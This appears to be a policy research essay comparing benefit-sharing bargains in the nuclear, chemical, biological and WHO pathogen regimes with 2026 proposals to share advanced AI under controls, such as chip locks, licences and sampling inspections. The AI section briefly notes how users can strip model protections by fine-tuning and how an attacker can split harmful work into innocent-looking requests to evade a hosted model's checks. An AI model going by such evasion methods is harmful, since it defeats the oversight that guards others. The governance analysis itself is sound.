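Nuclear energy programmes made American intelligence agencies much less likely to underestimate a country's progress towards nuclear weapons. But the agencies' assessments were barely more accurate overall, because they tended to exaggerate the danger instead. This tendency may still discourage governments from using a civil programme as cover, although it could also lead suppliers to punish countries unfairly. The sample may be biased, since governments choose which assessments to declassify.

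States seeking weapons were also more likely to face American sanctions if they had a nuclear energy programme. The United States had sanctions in place in 29% of the years in which states with an energy programme pursued weapons, compared with 8.9% for states without one.

Dependence on foreign nuclear supplies can influence a government's decisions about nuclear weapons, as it did in Taiwan. Taiwan relied on American enriched uranium and expected nuclear power to supply half its electricity. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most said that Taiwan had to accept them because the United States controlled its fuel supply. The United States and Canada put similar pressure on South Korea by threatening its civil nuclear plans. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on the United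 States for protection, so the threat to their civil nuclear programmes was only part of the pressure.

France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. South Africa used its civil programme to justify an enrichment plant that later made weapons material. India and Pakistan justified sensitive nuclear facilities in the same way, and the United States waived its sanctions against them when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. France faced no such sanctions. A country's dependence on suppliers therefore does little to restrain it if the suppliers are unwilling to use that dependence as leverage.

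That could become a bigger problem as the market changes. In 2017, American companies had won only four of the export contracts for the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Russia might refuse if the United States asked it to cut off a customer. Miller argued that the United States should stop demanding that its partners forgo enrichment and reprocessing, because they could buy from Russia instead. American exporters would then win more customers, and the US government would gain more influence, but some of those customers might build enrichment plants.

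### What so few cases can settle

The evidence links the spread of nuclear weapons most closely to transfers of bomb designs and weapons-grade material, and to help with enrichment or reprocessing. This makes technical sense, because making the material is the hardest part of building a bomb. It is plausible that fuel-cycle aid from the IAEA also contributed, but the evidence is weaker. Fuhrmann's warning about training and other broad civil cooperation deserves serious attention, but his evidence doesn't separate the effect of the help from the motives of the states that sought it. Power reactors supplied with foreign fuel appear to be the safest major form of assistance.

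More data of the same kind may not settle the remaining disagreements, because states rarely start nuclear weapons programmes. According to Miller, researchers have identified more than 30 supposedly significant predictors of proliferation. Some of these predictors are probably coincidences, because there are only about 15 new programmes to explain.

Deciding what counts as proliferation is also difficult. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries, 15 of which had energy programmes, developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. Some of them could build a bomb fairly quickly. Civil assistance may therefore have spread the ability to make weapons more widely than the weapons themselves. The studies count a country that has this ability but no weapons as a success for non-proliferation, but its neighbours may see it as a threat.

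### Did the benefits bring states into the NPT?

A benefit-sharing scheme also needs to attract states. *At What Cost Perfection?* describes shared nuclear technology and disarmament as what non-nuclear-weapon states required in return for joining the NPT. These states did ask for both, but a government that intended to sign anyway would also have had good reason to ask.

The timing suggests that the benefits were not decisive for many states. Sixty-two states signed the treaty on the first day, before the Geneva conference met, and nearly every other state eventually joined even though the conference never got the fund it sought. Expectations of future help may still have mattered, particularly to countries planning to build reactors.

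For many years a state could also get much of the benefit without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as India and Pakistan did when they bought power reactors. The United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities only in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1992. These changes would have made the civil benefits a stronger reason to join, so a useful test would be whether states that wanted reactors became more likely to join after each one.

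Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. But the selection problem applies to treaties as well as to assistance. States with no interest in a bomb had the least to lose by joining, and would probably not have acquired one anyway.

It is even harder to test whether benefits persuade states to stay in the treaty, because only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It did so in 2003, while the consortium was building it a power reactor under a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. The promised reactor did not keep North Korea in the treaty, although years of delays had given it reason to doubt the reactor would ever be finished.

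Most NPT members have no nuclear power stations, so they are unlikely to stay in the treaty for reactor fuel. They may value the IAEA's help with medicine and agriculture, but they may also stay because they don't want their neighbours to build nuclear weapons.

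## Chemical and biological agreements

Only a few countries can enrich uranium, so suppliers can sell reactor fuel without sharing enrichment technology. Chemical and biological weapons technology is much harder to withhold, because thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could go into a weapon, and a laboratory with one sample of a bacterium can grow more. The agreements in these fields therefore offer access to trade, training and, for viruses, vaccines.

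### What the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) came into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons and required parties that had them to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, but nobody could inspect the whole chemical industry, so routine checks concentrate on three lists, called schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain that the schedules rank chemicals by the risk they pose and how widely they are used commercially. The examples below come mostly from the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*.

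| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Thiodiglycol, DMMP, BZ | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine |
| Civil uses | Very few, such as medical research and some cancer drugs | Inks, dyes, flame retardants | Plastics, farm chemicals, shampoo |
| Trade between parties | For research, medicine or protection only | Allowed, with yearly declarations | Allowed, with yearly declarations |
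| Sale to a non-party | Banned | Banned since 29 April 2000 | Allowed with a certificate of end use |

A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals and acquire no more than one tonne a year. Parties need some of these chemicals, for example to test gas masks and alarms. By comparison, governments declared and then destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of stockpiles under the convention. A party must normally make its Schedule 1 chemicals at a single small plant, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare their production.

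Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before a Schedule 1 transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. No advance notice is needed for medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a poison that laboratories use to calibrate tests for contaminated shellfish.

Checks on Schedule 2 chemicals depend on quantity. A plant must declare itself if it handles more than 1 kg of BZ, an incapacitating agent. For the other chemicals, the threshold ranges from 100 kg to one tonne, depending on the type. A plant becomes open to inspection at ten times those amounts. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, normally stay no more than 96 hours, and may carry out no more than two routine inspections a year at any site (the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*). They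 look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and compare production with the plant's declarations.

Accounting for traded chemicals is much looser than nuclear accounting. The quantities that exporters and importers declare often disagree, usually because two countries treat mixtures differently, a clerk confuses units, or a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of a weapons programme. The OPCW writes to both governments and asks them to resolve the discrepancy.

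### Why the trade ban matters more than aid

The ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties took effect three years after the convention did. A country outside the convention can neither buy these chemicals from parties nor sell them to parties. Some products with low concentrations of the chemicals are exempt, as are packaged consumer goods.

The prospect of the ban probably helped bring in the United States, which ratified the convention four days before it came into force. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification and estimated that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, and the Senate also debated whether the convention would make the country safer. But the companies could identify the customers they might lose and had the money and contacts to press their case. A training programme seems unlikely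 to prompt a similar campaign.

Aid is a weaker incentive than the trade ban. Donors decide each year how much to give, so a government considering whether to join cannot tell what it will receive. The country may also have no company or ministry that expects to gain enough to lobby for membership. The trade ban applies automatically, costs the OPCW little and affects firms that already have business to lose. It also hurts non-parties more as membership grows, because they have fewer countries left to trade with. By contrast, countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could for many years buy reactors and fuel if they accepted safeguards on those items.

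Rautenbach and Kumar, writing for the OPCW, credit the trade measures with promoting universal membership, but they offer no data. Most countries had no chemical weapons and little reason to stay out anyway. The ban also has little effect on a country that trades few Schedule 2 chemicals or has strong military reasons to refuse. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and later used chemical weapons again. Trade pressure therefore seems to work best on countries with an export industry and no strong desire for chemical weapons.

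### Article XI and the OPCW's aid

Article XI contains the Chemical Weapons Convention's promise of benefits (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XI Economic and Technological Development*). It repeats the NPT's wording about the "fullest possible exchange". It also bars parties from maintaining restrictions on peaceful chemical trade among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" in the convention, and requires them to review their trade rules to bring them into line with the convention's purpose.

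Developing countries have long cited these clauses against the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries that coordinates licensing of chemical and biological goods. Its members require licences even for exports to other parties to the convention. The members reply that the convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they are obliged to refuse suspicious orders. The objectors have a stronger textual basis than in the nuclear case, because Article XI refers directly to trade restrictions. But the word "incompatible" leaves each exporter to judge its own rules, and the article creates no body to hear complaints from countries that could not buy goods.

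The OPCW trains chemists and engineers from developing countries, supports research and helps laboratories improve their analysis. It opened a Centre for Chemistry and Technology in May 2023, partly for this work. The convention separately promises help to any party that suffers or faces a chemical attack, which may be worth more to a threatened country than technical training. The OPCW calls the combination of control and promotion a "very delicate balancing-act", but some of the aid serves both aims. For example, it trains customs officers with the World Customs Organization, and officers who can recognise restricted chemicals speed up lawful trade and may catch smugglers.

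Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, count this support among the ways agreements encourage countries to take part. That is a fair description of its purpose, but not evidence that many countries joined because of it. The trade ban more plausibly influenced those that hesitated.

### Biological weapons and the missing inspectorate

Limits on quantity make little sense for living organisms. If a bacterium divides every 30 minutes and has enough nutrients and tank space, it goes through 30 divisions in 15 hours:

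1 mg × 2^30 ≈ 1.07 tonnes

A thief could grow a large stock of a dangerous organism from a sample too small for any inventory to show as missing. Many such organisms also occur in nature, and researchers need them to develop vaccines and treatments.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, restricts biological agents according to their purpose, banning types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article III forbids parties to transfer such agents or related equipment to anyone for weapons, or to help anyone acquire them. Article X commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of materials, equipment and information for peaceful uses, and requires them to implement the convention without hampering their economic or technological development. The wording of Article X largely follows the NPT's. The Soviet Union and its allies introduced the article in 1971,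 and non-aligned countries added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biological discoveries.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A small support unit in Geneva handles paperwork and meetings, and parties exchange voluntary reports about their laboratories. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party, and other governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets.

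The lack of inspectors also damages cooperation. In 2022 Russia accused American-supported laboratories in Ukraine of breaking the convention and took the complaint to the UN Security Council, which rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories did public health work and that they had described the partnership openly for years. Article X encourages this kind of help. A standing inspectorate could have given other governments an independent assessment of the accusation, though it could not have stopped Russia from making it. Without one, donors have to consider that their aid may draw similar accusations.

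### Cooperation against export controls

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued for decades about whether Article X obliges them to provide help or only to avoid obstructing peaceful work. Many developing countries see assistance as what they should receive in return for renouncing biological weapons. Western governments tend to regard the convention as a security treaty and prefer to fund measures such as biosecurity laws and outbreak preparedness.

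In 2011, the parties set up an online database to match requests for help with offers. By 2024 it held 76 requests and 30 offers, so even if every offer had met a different request, 46 would have gone unanswered. The match was worse in practice, because the requests were mainly for technology and help strengthening laboratories, while the offers were mainly for help carrying out the treaty. These figures don't measure total aid, because parties also provide a good deal outside the database.

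The sharper dispute is about export licences. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela say that sanctions and licence refusals keep medical supplies and equipment from them. Exporting countries reply that Article III requires them to control dangerous goods, that they refuse few requests and that sanctions usually exempt medicine. Both accounts may be true, because a company that fears trouble with the American authorities may decline an order from Iran without applying for a licence, and the official figures would not include the lost order.

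Some developing countries want a body under the convention to hear appeals against refused sales, a remedy that neither the NPT nor the CWC provides. But exporters sometimes base a refusal on secret intelligence, which they would be reluctant to show to a committee that might include the buyer's allies. Exporters would more readily accept a duty to give the buyer a brief reason, which would at least tell honest laboratories what they needed to fix.

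### The biological talks in 2026

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to develop one mechanism for cooperation and another for reviewing science. The promise on cooperation was key to reaching consensus that year, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025). A working group has since negotiated the details, along with verification and four other topics. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but ended that month's session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

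Under the current plan, a small steering group would run the cooperation programme and a trust fund, and a larger advisory group would also meet. The mechanism would help countries find assistance but would not rule on refused exports.

Funding is one of the unresolved issues. In August 2026, India reminded the other delegations that contributions to the fund were originally to be compulsory and had become voluntary as a concession to donors. The United States objected to accepting money from non-parties, which include the European Union. The Netherlands had already warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. Developing countries, which had given up guaranteed funding, therefore also risked losing some of the voluntary contributions.

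Delegates agreed a paragraph on transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but left part of it unresolved. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft by the end of the August session. But the rest includes the hardest questions, and any delegation can still block the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as deeply contested.

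The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If the group fails, its work could move elsewhere. A few delegates have wondered whether a different forum might serve better, and CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, the obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so developing countries would lose their treaty basis for demanding cooperation. They therefore have a reason to accept a modest mechanism now. Western governments also have a reason to compromise, because they would lose the best available forum for discussing verification.

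### Indonesia's influenza samples

Poorer countries often have virus samples that richer ones need, because vaccine makers have to work from recent strains and new strains may appear in countries that cannot afford the vaccine. For decades, national laboratories sent influenza samples without charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's main laboratories studied the samples, prepared strains for vaccines and passed these to manufacturers. The countries that had sent the samples had no special claim on the resulting vaccines.

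In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. By then H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that Indonesia had sovereign rights over viruses from its territory and should not have to give them away and then buy the resulting vaccine at a price it could not afford.

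Withholding the samples was dangerous because WHO's laboratories needed them to check whether the virus was becoming more transmissible between people or more resistant to drugs. Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer from a late warning. But the complaint was fair. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had advance contracts for much of the vaccine. WHO distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst had passed.

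Indonesia's withholding of virus samples worked at least partly, as WHO's members opened negotiations in May 2007 on sharing both viruses and benefits. Indonesia had material that manufacturers wanted, whereas the non-nuclear states that met in Geneva in 1968 had mainly their signatures to withhold.

### The influenza framework of 2011

The negotiations produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in May 2011. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal ones. Under the framework, governments should share samples quickly with WHO's network. By doing so, they consent to the network passing the samples on, so a company does not have to negotiate with each country of origin.

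Two standard contracts govern what happens next. One applies to laboratories inside the network, which should not seek patents on the samples. The other is between WHO and anyone outside the network who receives them, such as a vaccine company. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line;
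- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs;
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- grant such licences without royalties.

WHO can negotiate vaccine shares of 5 to 20%. Makers of diagnostic tests have fewer obligations, and universities need only consider contributing. Recipients must handle the viruses according to WHO guidelines and national safety standards, and may pass them only to others who have signed a contract with WHO. Disputes that the parties cannot settle themselves go to binding arbitration.

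Companies that use the network also pay WHO each year. Their combined contribution equals half the network's running costs, or about $28 million at the 2010 level. Most of it goes towards pandemic preparation in countries that need help.

The contract is more precise than anything in Article IV of the NPT. It sets percentages, names the company that owes them and provides for arbitration. It also links delivery to production, so a company cannot serve its richest customers first and send WHO whatever remains. However, no influenza pandemic has tested these promises since 2011. A government could still ban vaccine exports, as India largely did in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the contract might not get the doses out.

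The framework's biggest gap is genetic data. A company must sign a contract when it receives a physical sample, but it can avoid the contract by working only from a published genetic sequence, and the framework encourages the sharing of sequences. This gap matters more now than it did in 2007. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had published, without waiting for a sample of the virus.

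### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a wider treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, which covers both pathogen samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would make 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they are produced. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

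The world made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If every manufacturer had taken part, the shares would have been

- available to WHO: 11 billion × 0.20 = 2.2 billion doses
- of which donated: at least 11 billion × 0.10 = 1.1 billion doses

COVAX, the international scheme that supplied poorer countries, delivered about 0.9 billion vaccine doses that year. The new system could have more than doubled the supply, and much of it would have come earlier. But only manufacturers that sign contracts would have any obligations. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026. American companies could still sign, but their government is less likely to press them to do so.

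None of this applies yet, because countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until negotiators finish the annex that will contain its working rules (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). They missed their target of May 2026. Among other things, they have to define "pathogen with pandemic potential" and decide whether to exclude influenza viruses, which already have their own framework (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

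The main dispute is over who must sign a contract. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody can collect benefits from an unidentified user. Open databases let thousands of scientists start work on a new virus within hours, which is a strong argument for keeping them open. Universities and public health laboratories could probably keep quick access if only commercial manufacturers owed benefits, but WHO would still need a way to find out which sequences a company had used.

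African countries have proposed a stricter system in which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional hub for access and another with WHO on benefits (UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*). This would preserve the leverage Indonesia used in 2007, but it could slow the response to an outbreak. The leverage also might not last long, because once a virus crosses a border, a manufacturer can look for a sample or sequence from a country that asks for less.

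Biosecurity gets less attention in the agreement than vaccine supply. Parties are to apply existing laws and standards on biosafety, biosecurity and the export of pathogens, but no international inspectors would check the laboratories. WHO can limit physical samples to laboratories with suitable containment. Sequences are harder to control, and a skilled laboratory can build some viruses from them, as American researchers showed with poliovirus in 2002. Requiring users to identify themselves would help a little with security as well as benefit-sharing. But it would not stop someone who used a false name or copied the data from a colleague, so companies that sell synthetic DNA would still need to screen orders.

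Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced agreement, and negotiators plan more in January, February and March 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments again aim to complete the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Even if they do, 60 countries would have to ratify the Pandemic Agreement before it took effect.

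### The four arrangements compared

The table applies the same five questions used for the founding nuclear texts. The pathogen column combines the influenza framework and the Pandemic Agreement, though only the influenza framework is in operation.

| Question | Nuclear (NPT and IAEA) | Chemical (CWC) | Biological (BWC) | Pathogens (WHO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do states share? | Reactors, fuel, equipment and training | Trade in chemicals, training and help after an attack | Materials, equipment and knowledge, in no fixed amount | Samples and data in one direction; vaccines, drugs, tests and money in the other |
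| Who holds it? | Mostly supplier states; the IAEA holds a small fuel reserve | Companies and governments | Companies, laboratories and governments | Countries and WHO's laboratories hold samples; manufacturers hold the products |
| Who qualifies? | Mainly states that accept safeguards | Parties; non-parties can buy only Schedule 3 chemicals | Parties, though each exporter decides on sales | Countries in need; manufacturers get samples if they sign a contract |
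| What checks apply? | IAEA accounting and inspection | Declarations and OPCW inspection | Voluntary reports and national export controls | Contract terms and national safety rules |
| What happens after a breach or a refusal? | The IAEA can report a breach to the Security Council and stop its help; its fuel bank covers some refusals | Parties can suspend a violator's rights and refer it to the UN; a refused buyer has no appeal | A party can complain to the Security Council; a refused buyer has no appeal | Arbitration under the influenza contract; the annex has yet to settle the rules for other pathogens |

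## Proposals to share advanced AI on similar terms

No treaty yet gives states a share of advanced AI in return for accepting controls on it. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to do this, many of which borrow openly from the nuclear bargain. The proposals mostly concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train such a model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

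### What states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money. The table divides these further because the supplier keeps much more control over some than others.

| What states share | Who holds it | Can the supplier measure its use? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
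|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium, for comparison | The recipient | Yes, with inspections | In practice, only future deliveries |
| Chips shipped to the recipient | The recipient | It can count the chips but not easily see what they compute | Only future sales and support, unless the chips contain a lock |
| Computing time in the supplier's data centre | The supplier | Yes, in chip-hours | Yes, at once |
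| Training methods and data | Anyone with a copy | No | No |
| Technical training | The engineers who receive it | Only how many people attend | No |
| Hosted access to a model | The developer | Yes, request by request | Yes, at once |
| Model weights | Anyone with a copy | No | No |
| Money | Governments, a fund or individuals | Through audits | Only future payments |

Computing power is the most flexible of the development resources. A recipient can use it to train a small model, fine-tune an existing one (train it further for a particular job) or run an application. States could pool it, as European governments pool money for particle physics at CERN, or pay cloud companies to give certain users a discount. But chips are of little use to a country that lacks engineers, electricity or internet connections. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan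 Africa only 37% were online in 2023.

A recipient with access to a finished model does not need to develop one. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface for other software). Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. A threshold of 1% of world output would be more than $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever earned. A company can easily make such a promise while the profits look remote, but it will be more tempted to break it as the sums grow. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess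 to its non-profit parent, then abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, though in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

### Comparing uranium with chips, weights and hosted access

Model weights are the hardest of these to share safely. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. At 100 megabytes a second, copying it takes

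10^12 / 10^8 = 10,000 seconds, or under three hours

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner cannot discover the theft by checking its stock, as a nuclear plant can when material is missing. In this respect weights are more like the centrifuge designs that Khan took from the Netherlands than like uranium. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall weights after release and that users can bypass the built-in protections by fine-tuning the model.

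Chips are more like the centrifuges themselves, because they are physical, scarce and hard to make, and can be used for harmless or dangerous work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Suppliers could therefore control chips more easily than nuclear equipment, at least while those few companies keep their lead.

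Hosted access gives the supplier more control than a delivery of reactor fuel does, because the supplier can count every request, refuse some of them and stop the service within minutes. It is more like selling electricity across a border from a reactor that the supplier owns.

A company that provides access to its model cannot be sure what a customer is doing, because someone planning an attack can divide the work into requests that each look innocent. A customer can also train a rival model on the model's answers, and some companies limit access for this reason. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that such limits can also prevent socially valuable uses that need deeper access to the model.

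*Sharing the AI Windfall*, which looks at benefit-sharing from the American government's point of view, distinguishes it from power-sharing, though not sharply. Providing medical software or a share of profits is benefit-sharing, while providing the means to train a frontier model is power-sharing. Access to a hosted frontier model is harder to classify because a government could use it to plan a vaccination campaign or to find weaknesses in another country's computer networks.

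### Proposals that make access conditional

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested that governments and companies pool resources in a joint project, the Frontier AI Collaborative. Membership and access to the project's safe technology could be a reward for countries that regulated AI more strictly or limited its military use. The paper called this idea speculative.

In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, who had led the work on the Windfall Clause, proposed "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also prevent non-members from undercutting these commitments, for example through export controls on chips. These conditions make the plan more like the NPT than Atoms for Peace.

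Belfield's more detailed scheme would create an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would promote access to the technology while developing safety rules and checking that members follow them. The checks would apply to frontier training runs and large data centres. Companies would notify their government before a large run, assess its risks, protect the weights from theft and submit the model to independent tests. The agency would monitor whether each country enforced these rules.

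Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. Belfield proposes introducing it in stages, starting with a registry that numbers every chip, then random audits, and later control features on the chips themselves. The incentive to comply resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade ban and would be much stronger than the incentive in the NPT's original terms, which let countries outside the treaty buy reactors.

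Both O'Keefe and Belfield rely on supplier states to enforce the conditions together. Such an agreement would be much weaker if one major chip-making country sold chips to any buyer, just as South Africa's uranium undercut Canada's conditions in 1963.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the needs of developing countries. It has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The second and third can conflict, because a country that learns to build advanced models also learns to build dangerous ones.

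The specific measures that came out of an expert workshop at Oxford mostly avoid this conflict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommended that India host a shared facility offering computing credits, training and models in many languages. It also recommended that governments commit to open-weight models and responsible licences, and suggested patent pools like those that made some medicines cheaper. Because it prioritised models that need few resources, most of what would be shared is well behind the frontier.

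*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) distinguishes less carefully between resources. It recommends "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to help developing countries catch up, and cites the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a precedent. Suppliers can control computing time while they provide it, but they lose control of an algorithm once the recipient has learned it.

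The strictest proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears AI could cause human extinction. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people keep access to existing safe applications. Continued access mainly preserves a benefit countries already have, so it may reassure those that use AI heavily but gives those with little access much less reason to join.

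### Locks inside the chips

A supplier normally loses control of chips once it ships them, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to keep some control. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. This processor could prove to an outsider that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the data or the model. It could also require an unexpired licence for certain calculations, such as those above a set scale.

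An international body could, for example, issue six-month licences and renew them only for countries that passed an audit. A country that broke the rules could still use its chips for ordinary work, but large training runs would stop when the licence expired. The supplier could therefore withdraw the most sensitive use of the chips even though the recipient physically held them.

Rival states would both have to trust the locks on AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that they design the lock together and justify each choice, so that nobody can easily insert a secret weakness. Alternatively, each chip could carry two checking processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if their results differed. Inspectors would monitor the factories, and a registry would list chip plants, data centres and AI chips without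 locks.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a share *p*, the chance that they pick at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Compromised devices | Chance that a one-in-a-thousand sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

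This assumes that inspectors recognise a compromised device when they examine it. A secret frontier training run needs many chips, so sampling should work well against it. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device. Sampling would offer almost no protection against that, so protecting the weights would depend on the enclosure and on security at the data centre.

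None of these controls are ready for use between states that distrust each other. Dennis and colleagues say they need substantial further research, and Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security chips to fall short of what a treaty would require. Older chips without locks would also remain in circulation for years.

### Proposals and politics in 2026

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an arrangement similar to the nuclear one. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted a forum to set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The United States would lead the forum, although he did not want any single country to dominate AI.

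Sam Altman's address to the UN Security Council on 23 September focused on rules. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents. *Waffling at the UN* (Kampmark, 2026), a hostile column, quotes his call for secure channels to share "emerging vulnerabilities and new threats". Such warnings would benefit every country, but neither account mentions an offer of models or computing power in return for compliance.

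The American government has shown little interest in a global version. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports that President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that, at the Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulation.

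This makes an American-led club of the kind Altman described more plausible than a UN agency, though it might differ from his proposal. The United States could promote American AI abroad for commercial and strategic reasons and ask customers for political support without asking them to limit dangerous models.

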